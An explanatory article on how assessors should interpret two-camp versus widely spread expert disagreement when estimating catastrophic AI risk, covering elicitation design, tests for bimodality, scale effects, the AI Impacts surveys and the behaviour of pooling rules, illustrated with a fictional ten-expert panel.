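# Persistent Two-Sided Expert Disagreement as Evidence in AI Risk Assessments

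## How expert opinion enters an AI risk assessment

An AI risk assessment estimates how likely an AI system is to cause a given harm and how severe that harm would be. The assessor can count past cases of some harms, but others, including the most severe, have no past cases, so the assessor asks experts for their judgment. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect these judgments, often as probabilities, when data are scarce.

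When experts who give such judgments disagree, their answers may scatter widely around a middle view or form two groups with hardly anyone in between. These two patterns need different interpretations, even though the average answer can be the same in both.

### Why assessors ask experts

Risk estimates usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in the past. An insurer who models floods can check the model against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no such check for models of catastrophic AI risk, because the catastrophes have not occurred. Waiting for that data would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help people avoid the catastrophes.

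Assessors have more historical evidence for some AI risks than for others. Specialists in cyberattacks have decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws. Specialists in biological weapons have far less. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the base rate of attempted, sophisticated modern bioattacks is effectively zero, so experts have to reason about attacks that never took place. There is even less history for loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. For a cyberattack, an assessor can first estimate the risk without AI and then estimate how much AI adds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that loss of control has no such baseline.

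Tests of AI systems fill only part of the gap. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, can indicate that a model has some capability, but not how often people will misuse it or with what result. Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as partly a way to make up for this shortcoming, and they warn that relying on it too much shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment. They also observe that experts struggle to give informed answers without data to calibrate on. Assessors therefore rely most on experts for the risks where experts have the least data.

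Governments still want these estimates. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, commits its signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their models, and lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

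### One estimate, from question to decision

Suppose a government agency recruits ten experts to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within a fixed period. Six answer 1% and four answer 50%. This panel is fictional and its numbers are tidier than real ones, but it is enough to show what happens to a disagreement before a decision is made.

The agency first has to write a question that all ten experts read in the same way. In a project for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, Baret, Révai and colleagues asked computer scientists whether AI could solve questions from tests designed for people. Some of the scientists judged whether a system could answer those particular questions, while others treated them as samples of a broad ability and judged that ability instead. If four of the agency's experts count a large industrial accident as a catastrophe and the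 other six count only human extinction, the panel may not disagree about the world, but the agency could not tell that from the ten numbers. Careful wording helps but does not remove every difference. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, note that people with similar training who look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

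The agency also has to choose between asking for a probability, from 0 to 100%, and asking for a level of agreement on an ordered scale, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Survey researchers call the second kind a Likert scale. Agreement scales are easy to fill in, and they suit statements that have no probability, such as that a safeguard is worth its cost. But when experts are judging how likely an event is, these scales can hide disagreement. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% may well agree that "AI poses a risk of catastrophe that governments should take seriously", since 1% is a lot for a catastrophe, and so may an expert who puts it at 50%. The agency would see ten people in agreement. A yes-or-no question can also hide the disagreement. If the agency asks whether a catastrophe is more likely than not, all ten experts should answer no.

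A probability alone doesn't show how sure the expert is of it. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The distance between the limits shows how unsure each expert is, or within-expert uncertainty. Between-expert disagreement is the distance between different experts' best guesses. Either can be large while the other is small. For example, ten experts might agree on a best guess of 20% while each admits that the truth might be 2% or 60%, or they might each be quite certain and contradict one another.

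Many assessors collect experts' answers through a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds. Each expert first answers alone. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the experts' reasons, and the experts may revise their own answers. The organisers can repeat this until the answers stop changing or meet a consensus threshold, a level of agreement that the study has set. Anonymity is meant to keep experts from deferring to a famous or forceful colleague, and the feedback lets them learn of evidence that only one or two others knew. Baret and colleagues expect the feedback to increase agreement.

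Variants of the method add a discussion. Murray and colleagues use one called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", in which experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates and then estimate again. Only the second estimates go into the result. If the agency does the same and publishes nothing about the first round, readers cannot tell whether the six and the four held those positions from the start, drew closer or moved apart. Sometimes the record lacks the experts' final views instead. In the OECD project, experts explained in a meeting how they would change their ratings, and Baret and colleagues invited them to do so, but they did not go back to the survey, so the ratings on file no longer matched their views.

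Next comes pooling. An aggregation rule is a formula that turns many experts' answers into one number or one distribution, and producing that one result is often the declared aim of the exercise: *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the goal of every elicitation method as a single probability distribution that represents expert opinion. The simplest rule is the mean, the sum of the answers divided by their number. For the agency's panel it is

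(6 × 1% + 4 × 50%) / 10 = 20.6%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. With ten experts, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 1% here, so the median is 1%. From the same ten answers, the two rules give the agency figures that differ by a factor of twenty, and more complex formulas give still other figures.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends diverse panels because averaging cancels out individual biases. This works when the experts err in different directions around the same truth. That is a poor description of a panel in which six people estimate 1% and four estimate 50%. Baret and colleagues want a single estimate for the sake of decision-makers, but they make an exception for this case and allow "perhaps two or three if there are distinct schools of thought".

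Pooling expert estimates can preserve a disagreement. Murray and colleagues' simulation repeatedly draws one expert at random and runs the whole risk model with that expert's numbers. With the agency's panel, about six runs in ten would use 1% and four in ten would use 50%, so a chart of the results could still show two humps. Reducing the results to one expected value removes the humps. Murray and colleagues also use simulated experts, which are language models instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They take a plain mean of these estimates, which discards the pattern immediately.

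The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* allows a report to give a risk estimate as a probability distribution, or as coarsely as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". From the coarse version, a reader cannot tell how many experts the estimate was based on or whether any of them disagreed.

In the last step, signatories of the code compare the estimated risk with criteria set beforehand and decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model. If the agency had a similar rule with a limit of 10%, the mean would put the risk above the limit and the median would put it below, so the decision would depend on a choice of formula that the person deciding may never have heard of. Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers bring their own aims and tolerance for risk. They also say decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models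 or values, which a pooled percentage doesn't show.

### Four shapes of disagreement

In a second panel, all ten experts give estimates of about 20%. The mean is about 20%, as in the first panel, so an agency that received only the two means would have little reason to treat the panels differently.

Spread, skew and peaks help distinguish such panels. Spread is how far apart the answers lie, often measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean. Skew is how much further the answers stretch to one side than to the other. A peak is a value, or a narrow range of values, where answers pile up, with fewer on either side. The four panels below are fictional. The tight cluster is the panel that agrees on about 20%, and the panel with two peaks is the agency's original ten.

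| Shape | Ten answers (%) | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight cluster | 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Wide single hump | 2, 8, 13, 17, 19, 21, 23, 27, 32, 38 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Long tail | 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 14, 25, 45, 75 | 20 | 9 | 22 |
| Two peaks | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 20.6 | 1 | 24 |

In the tight cluster, 20% is a fair description of what everybody thinks. In the wide single hump, the experts' answers range from 2% to 38%, but they are concentrated towards the middle, which is still roughly 20%. These answers form one loose group, though somebody who saw only the standard deviation of 10 points might suspect that the panel was divided.

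The long tail is the shape most easily mistaken for a split. Most experts in the long-tailed panel give low answers, but a few high ones pull the mean up to 20% while the median stays at 9%. The two-peaked panel also has a median far below its mean, and its standard deviation is nearly the same. But no one in the two-peaked panel answered between 1% and 50%, whereas the long-tailed answers thin out gradually, through 14%, 25% and 45% to 75%, with no cluster of high answers. With only ten answers, a gap can arise by chance, which is why statisticians have devised tests for a second peak.

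A distribution of answers is bimodal if it has two separate peaks with few answers between them. The experts around each peak form a camp, whatever their job or employer. Camps might arise over loss of control, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces disagreement about that risk to differing expectations of what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. If six experts believe that AI will never gain the necessary abilities and four believe that it soon will, the two groups could give very different probabilities of loss of control even if they agreed on everything else.

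None of the agency's ten experts thinks the chance of a catastrophe is anywhere near 20%, while all ten on the other panel do. A report can still summarize both panels with the same line, "experts put the risk at about 20%". Anyone who relies on that line has to work out what an assessor misses by seeing only the average.

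## How to tell a real split from a wide spread

An assessor who has every expert's answer, not just the average, can check whether the answers form two camps. Statistical tests for such a split work best on large samples, but an expert panel may have only 20 or 30 members. Most of the tests can also give a false positive when the answers have a long tail, the experts round their numbers or the scale is unsuitable.

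### Looking for a second peak

The simplest check is to plot the raw answers along a line from 0 to 100%, with one dot per expert. A histogram is riskier because whoever draws it chooses where the bars start and how wide they are, and with 20 answers a different choice can create or remove a gap. A dot plot avoids this problem, but people easily read meaning into gaps that arose by chance. If 20 people picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random, the widest empty stretch would average about 17 points, and with 30 people about 13. A panel of 20 with nobody between 30% and 45% may therefore not be split into camps.

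J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published what is now called Hartigan's dip test in 1985. It uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of experts who answered at or below each value. The curve climbs steeply where answers pile up and stays flat where there are none. If the answers have one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter afterwards, while two peaks make it steep, flat and then steep again. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the panel's curve and the closest possible curve with a single peak. To judge whether a dip is large, the analyst draws many random samples of the same size as the panel from a flat distribution, the single-peaked shape that is hardest to tell from two peaks. If fewer than 5% of those samples have a dip as large as the panel's, the analyst rejects a single peak.

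The fictional agency's ten answers, six at 1% and four at 50%, have a dip of 0.2, which is above the 5% cut-off for ten answers. Answers within a real camp rarely agree so closely. Suppose experts belong to two equally large camps, each camp's answers follow a bell curve of the same width, and the centres are three standard deviations apart. This distribution has two peaks, but its dip is only about 0.02, and a sample of 30 needs a dip of about 0.08 to reach the cut-off. The test would usually miss the split, so finding no split in a panel of 30 is weak evidence that the experts form one group.

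The bimodality coefficient is easier to calculate, since it needs only the number of answers and two summary statistics:

BC = (s² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here n is the number of answers, s is their skewness and k is their excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a bell curve. In large samples the coefficient is about 1/3 for a bell curve, 5/9 (0.556) for a flat distribution and 1 for answers that take only two values. Analysts usually treat anything above 5/9 as a sign of two peaks.

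Skewness also raises the coefficient. Of the four fictional panels in the previous section, the tight cluster scores 0.23 and the wide single hump 0.25, both well below the cut-off. The two-peaked panel scores 0.60, but the long-tailed panel scores 0.61 even though it has no second peak. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe tend to cluster near zero with a long tail to the right, so the coefficient is likely to produce false alarms on this question.

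A mixture model treats the answers as coming from two overlapping bell curves. Software looks for the centres, widths and share of experts in each curve that would make the observed answers most probable. The analyst then compares this fit with that of a single bell curve, after a penalty for the extra complexity. Two curves require five estimated numbers and one curve requires two, so with 20 experts a few answers can decide the outcome. Skewed data can also mislead, because the software fits a narrow curve to the bulk of a long-tailed group and a wide one to the tail, which a careless analyst reports as two camps. Repeated answers cause a worse problem. If several experts say exactly 5%, the software can shrink one curve to a spike at 5%, and the apparent fit improves as the spike narrows. Analysts prevent this by setting a minimum width, but the result can then depend on the width they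 set.

Even a correct mixture model need not have two peaks. Two equal curves of the same width merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Ashman's D, which Keith Ashman and two fellow astronomers proposed in 1994, measures the separation:

D = √2 × |m₁ − m₂| / √(s₁² + s₂²)

The m's are the two means and the s's are the two standard deviations. A value above 2 counts as a clean separation, but calculating D presupposes that there are two groups. If an analyst splits the wide single hump from the previous section into its lower five and upper five answers, the means are 11.8% and 28.2%, both standard deviations are 6.9 points, and D is 2.4. Any hump will look well separated once it is cut in half, so D is useful for describing how far apart two camps are only when there is other evidence that they exist.

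### How the scale changes the shape

All of these results depend on the scale. Analysts often convert a probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that 50% becomes 0, 20% becomes −1.39, 1% becomes −4.6 and 0.01% becomes −9.2. This scale suits beliefs that people build up from evidence because under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each independent piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount of log-odds, whatever the starting point. If experts weigh many small considerations a little differently, their answers should form roughly a bell curve in log-odds.

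Suppose a large group of experts has no camps, and their answers form a single bell curve in log-odds with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. If we sort those answers into five equal-width probability bins, the first bin ends at 20%, or −1.39 in log-odds. That is 0.46 standard deviations below the mean, so the bin holds 32% of the answers. The same calculation gives the shares in the other bins.

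| Probability | Log-odds | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | below −1.39 | 32% |
| 20–40% | −1.39 to −0.41 | 12% |
| 40–60% | −0.41 to 0.41 | 11% |
| 60–80% | 0.41 to 1.39 | 12% |
| 80–100% | above 1.39 | 32% |

The last column looks like a divided field, with a third of the experts at each end and few in the middle. The middle bins are nearly empty because each covers less than one unit of log-odds, while the end bins have no outer limit. Even without bins, the smooth curve of probabilities has two peaks when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is above 1.41. With enough answers, a dip test on the probability scale would correctly detect the two peaks, even though no expert in the example belongs to a camp.

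*Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, cited a poll on AI extinction with a "strong bi-modal distribution". It argued that small disagreements would have produced a bell curve, so people must be using fundamentally different methods to estimate the risk. A commenter replied that the poll gave no evidence of two peaks. It had offered four ranges of probability, and the two popular ones were at the ends, where the ranges are unbounded in log-odds. According to the commenter, the results fitted a single bell curve in log-odds, with a mean of about −2.5 (a probability of 8%) and a standard deviation of about 5, with weak signs of a skew towards the lowest range, 0–1%.

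The commenter was right that the poll didn't show a split, but the fit doesn't prove that there was only one group either, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can easily match four percentages that must add up to 100. The answers may form a single hump, in which case the post's assumption of two methods of estimation was unnecessary. Even then, people disagree widely. With a standard deviation of 5, the range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from about 0.06% to 92%.

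The scale can also hide a split. If half of a panel says 0.01% and the other half says 1%, their answers differ by a factor of a hundred, but on a chart from 0 to 100% they form a single clump at the left edge. An analyst should therefore run any test on both the probability scale and the log-odds scale. Converting the fictional long-tailed panel's answers to log-odds lowers its bimodality coefficient from 0.61 to 0.52, and the false alarm disappears. The agency's two-peaked panel scores 0.60 on both scales.

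### Rounding, zeros, bins and ambiguous questions

People tend to round their probability estimates, which can make a wide spread look like a split. Suppose the true opinions of 30 experts run smoothly from about 4% to 25%, but ten of them write 5%, ten write 10% and ten write 20%. The dip is then 0.17, about twice the cut-off, because the test assumes that answers can take any value and so treats each cluster of identical answers as a peak. An analyst can correct for this by rounding the random comparison samples in the same way. It is harder to correct for people who write 50% when they mean they have no idea.

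Answers at the ends of the scale need similar care. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, AI researchers estimated how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing improvement or other inputs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. A chart of those answers could show a cluster at each end even if the researchers didn't disagree.

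Answers of 0% also have no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to drop them or replace them with a small number, and the choice affects the shape of the distribution. Replacing a zero with 0.1% gives log-odds of −6.9, while using one in a million gives −13.8, which is far enough away to create a second peak. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, suggests in AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Grace points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. It could make a large difference to a test for two peaks in log-odds.

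Some surveys offer ranges instead of a blank to fill in. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a book talk at Harvard, a self-selected group and not an expert panel, using seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each end range would get 5% of the answers and each of the middle three would get 20%. A bar chart would then show a hump in the middle caused entirely by the widths of the ranges. Dividing each count by the width of its range removes the hump, but the resulting chart is correct only for the probability scale. In log-odds, the end ranges are unbounded.

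An ambiguous question can also create apparent camps, as when the agency's experts differ over what counts as a catastrophe. In the forum poll *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future, as doom. No statistical test can distinguish differing definitions from real disagreement, so the survey has to define its terms or ask each expert which definition they used.

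### The AI Impacts surveys

The organisers of the AI Impacts surveys have asked AI researchers similar questions since 2016, which makes the surveys a good place to apply these checks. They recruit people who have recently published papers at leading AI conferences. In 2022 they contacted half of the authors from two conferences and received 738 responses, a 17% response rate. In October 2023 they contacted authors from five conferences and a journal, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses, a 15% rate. They gave random groups different versions of some questions to keep the survey short and to measure the effect of wording.

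The table shows four questions from 2023. Each respondent saw one of the first three, and everyone saw the last. For the last question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes. The figures come from Grace and colleagues' journal article and its preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

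| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

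The wording of a question affects the answers. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave higher answers. The effect was far larger for forecasts of timing. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming people at all tasks, but not until 2116 when it was about machines being able to do all occupations. An analyst who mixed answers to the two versions without tracking who saw which could easily find two humps in the distribution, even if the people in them didn't disagree.

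On the first question in the table, the mean is more than three times the median. That rules out a symmetrical hump, but it fits both a long tail and two peaks. The preprint also gives an interquartile range (the span of the middle half of answers) of 19 points. The lower end of that range must lie between 0 and the median of 5%, so the upper end lies between 19% and 24%. 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and only about a quarter were above the upper end, so at least a fifth of all respondents answered between 10% and 24%. This means there is no empty stretch just above the median. The tail is thick, because the answers above the upper end must average between about 32% and 55% to produce the overall mean.

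Grace's figures for the "extremely bad" question also suggest a wide spread rather than a split. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that 9% gave it at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. About 39% therefore answered between 10% and 50%, a range that would contain few people if the field were divided into sceptics and people expecting disaster. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% fell to 38%, and one in ten gave at least 25%.

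Respondents also didn't divide into separate groups of optimists and pessimists. In 2023, 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance. When asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". They disagreed about whether slower or faster was better, but most chose one of the three middle options.

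One result in the journal article suggests two groups, but it is poor evidence of a camp until someone explains why it is hard to reconcile with the survey's overall figure. Among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71% reportedly gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. Overall, 38% of respondents gave such an answer. The two groups contain 1,734 people, so the overall figure can be right only if about 3% of the other 970 respondents answered this way.

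The published numbers therefore look more like one long tail than two peaks, but a smaller second peak, for instance at 50%, could be hidden in the tail. Grace and colleagues report no test for a second peak, such as a dip test, and nobody else appears to have published one for these surveys, although the anonymised answers are public. Even if the answers to one question don't form two peaks, beliefs could still cluster across several questions, as they do in a survey by Severin Field.

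These surveys record what researchers used to think. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace ran another wave in 2024, but in mid-2026 AI Impacts' FAQ still described its results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but they were answering a different question, about pace, so the two figures don't measure a trend.

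### The dispute over who declined to answer

The distribution of answers also depends on who responds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that the 2023 survey put sceptics off. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation as an unsolicited request for work, and suspected that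 junior people were more likely to reply.

AI Impacts answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have decided whether to take part based on their views about risk. Of those who began answering, 95% finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The organisers also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as others to respond, which supports Mitchell's suspicion, but their answers were similar. Among them, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. People who had hardly thought about the social impacts of advanced AI had little reason to join a survey out of worry, yet their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as the whole group's.

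This is a good defence of the median, but Dietterich's case shows a gap in it, since someone who reads the questions and leaves never counts as having started. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey answered nothing. If all of them had put the risk at zero, the share giving at least 10% on the first extinction question would have fallen from 47% to 40%, a noticeable change but not a reversal. A much larger unknown is how the roughly 15,000 people who received the invitation but never opened the survey would have answered.

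The defence is weaker for the shape of the distribution. If convinced sceptics don't respond, a peak near zero can shrink or vanish. If people without strong views don't respond, the middle thins out and a single peak can start to look like two. Comparing citations, gender and employers can't detect either effect unless those traits are closely correlated with opinion. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they opposed what such surveys lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how many sceptics are missing.

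## What averages and medians do to a divided panel

An assessor who suspects that a panel has two camps may still have to report a single number. On the agency's panel, six experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and four put it at 50%. The usual aggregation rules give results from 1% to 20.6% for this panel. They differ so much because each rule suits a different explanation of the disagreement.

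### The formulas

The experts' probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, and expert i has weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to one. If the assessor has no reason to trust some experts more than others, every weight is 1/n.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights this is the ordinary mean, 20.6% for the agency's panel.

The logarithmic pool raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that all possible outcomes add up to 100%. For the agency's panel, the product is 0.01^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 = 0.048 for a catastrophe and 0.99^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 = 0.753 for no catastrophe. Together they make 0.801, so the pooled probability of a catastrophe is 0.048/0.801, or 6.0%. For a yes-or-no event this is the same as the geometric mean of the odds:

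p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

The easiest way to calculate it is to average the experts' log-odds. Here the average is 0.6 × (−4.6) + 0.4 × 0 = −2.76, which converts back to a probability of 6.0%.

A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the remaining n − 2k. Dropping one answer from each end of the agency's panel leaves five at 1% and three at 50%, which average 19.4%. Dropping four from each end leaves only the two middle answers, so the trimmed mean becomes the median.

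The table shows what happens when one expert, and then another, moves from the low camp to the high camp.

| Rule | Six at 1%, four at 50% | Five at each | Four at 1%, six at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (mean) | 20.6% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped from each end) | 19.4% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Logarithmic pool (geometric mean of odds) | 6.0% | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| Median | 1% | 25.5% | 50% |

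The mean rises by 4.9 points with each expert who changes sides, but the median jumps from one camp's answer to the other's. In a panel with a single hump, many answers lie close to the middle, so one expert crossing it shifts the median only slightly. In the agency's panel, the next answer up from 1% is 50%, so whoever recruits the experts could decide the median through the choice of two experts. The median also doesn't depend on how far the minority is from the majority. If the four high experts said 99% instead of 50%, the median would still be 1%, while the mean would rise to 40.2% and the logarithmic pool to 28.5%.

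The logarithmic pool gives extra influence to answers near 0 or 100%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. Their logarithmic pool is about 3%, and their mean is about 25%. An answer of 50% is zero on the log-odds scale, or no evidence either way, so it only dilutes the other expert's strong opinion.

This influence becomes a veto if one of the agency's six low experts writes 0% instead of 1%. The product for a catastrophe then contains a zero, so the logarithmic pool is 0% however high the other nine answers are, short of 100%. The mean would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. One answer of 100% would likewise force the logarithmic pool to 100%, and a panel with both answers would have no logarithmic pool. An analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but that number then largely determines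 the result. The pool is 4.8% if the analyst uses 0.1%, 2.5% with one in a million and 1.2% with one in a billion. This problem arises in practice because surveys of AI researchers contain many zeros, some of which may be rounded.

### What each rule preserves

A pooling rule has the marginalisation property if it gives the same probability for a combined event whether the analyst adds up the parts before or after pooling. Suppose the agency wants to divide the risk of catastrophe between misuse and loss of control. The six low experts put 0.9% on misuse and 0.1% on loss of control, while the four high experts put 10% on misuse and 40% on loss of control. The linear pool gives 4.5% for misuse and 16.1% for loss of control, which add up to 20.6%, as before. The logarithmic pool gives 3.0% and 1.4%, a total of 4.4%, but it gave 6.0% for catastrophe as a whole. With the logarithmic pool, the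 agency can therefore change its estimate of the total risk by listing more or fewer ways for a catastrophe to happen.

The median probabilities for a set of outcomes may not add up to 100%, even when each expert's probabilities do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The median answers were 38.3%, 50% and 10%, which add up to 98.3%. The means were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14%, which add up to 100%.

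A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if experts can update on shared evidence before or after pooling and get the same result. Suppose all ten experts consider a safety test result four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. The low experts should move from 1% to 3.9% and the high experts from 50% to 80%. The linear pool of these new answers is 34.3%. If the agency instead updates its published figure of 20.6% without going back to its experts, it gets 50.9%. The logarithmic pool gives 20.2% either way, because the evidence adds the same amount to each expert's log-odds and therefore to their average. This works only if the weights add up to one, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out.

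The linear pool's higher figure has some justification. The test result was less surprising to the high experts than to the low ones, so someone who wasn't sure which camp to believe should now trust the high camp more. Updating the pooled figure automatically raises the high camp's share of the weight from 40% to 62%, while polling the experts again and weighting them equally leaves it at 40%.

No formula can have both properties, according to a result that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) takes from the statistician Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues. The paper also reports that Dennis Lindley, and separately Christian Genest and James Zidek, objected to judging formulas by these properties, arguing that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one.

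External Bayesianity also doesn't apply when the sources being combined rest on distinct data, as *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes. Suppose two experts both start at 10%, and each then sees a separate, independent piece of evidence that raises the estimate to 20%. Someone who knew both pieces would estimate 36%. The mean, the median and the logarithmic pool all give 20%, because they satisfy a condition that *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls unanimity, which requires the pool to match the experts whenever they agree. In this case, unanimity prevents these rules from combining the experts' separate evidence.

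The right rule therefore depends on what each expert knows. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives some conditions under which a generalised linear pool is the best possible summary, and others under which a generalised logarithmic pool is. An assessor rarely knows which conditions hold, but can still ask which come closest to describing a panel.

The linear pool makes most sense when experts rely on rival theories and the assessor thinks one is right but can't tell which. If each of the agency's experts is equally likely to be right, there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 50%, so the overall probability is the mean of their estimates. The main objection is about calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging different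 well-calibrated forecasts produces forecasts that are not well calibrated, because they stay too close to the middle.

The case for the logarithmic pool is strongest when experts have seen much the same evidence and each misjudges its strength a little. Averaging their log-odds then averages their readings of the evidence, and some of the errors cancel out. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites studies in which the method performed very well on real forecasts. Those tests needed questions whose answers later became known, so they can't be run on forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened.

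Medians and trimmed means discount answers far from the rest, which protects against typing errors, misread questions and experts who exaggerate to influence the result. This is reasonable if the answers are mistakes, but four experts out of ten who agree with one another are unlikely to have all made the same typing error.

The mean has the best justification of these rules because a panel with two camps looks more like a disagreement between theories than scattered readings of the same evidence. But 20.6% is useful only as an overall probability, and whether the agency should pool the answers at all is a separate question.

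### Pooling whole distributions

Many studies ask experts for a range or a full probability distribution instead of a single number. Both pools extend to this case. If expert i's distribution has density pᵢ(x), the linear pool is the weighted sum of the densities and the logarithmic pool is their weighted product, rescaled so that the total probability is one:

linear: p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

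logarithmic: p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ

Suppose the agency's experts express their uncertainty as bell curves in log-odds, all with a standard deviation of 1. The six low experts centre theirs on −4.6 (1%) and the four high experts centre theirs on 0 (50%). The linear pool averages the curves. Because the two centres are more than two standard deviations apart, the result has two peaks, with the higher one at −4.6. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls this rule "highly democratic", since every curve keeps its influence.

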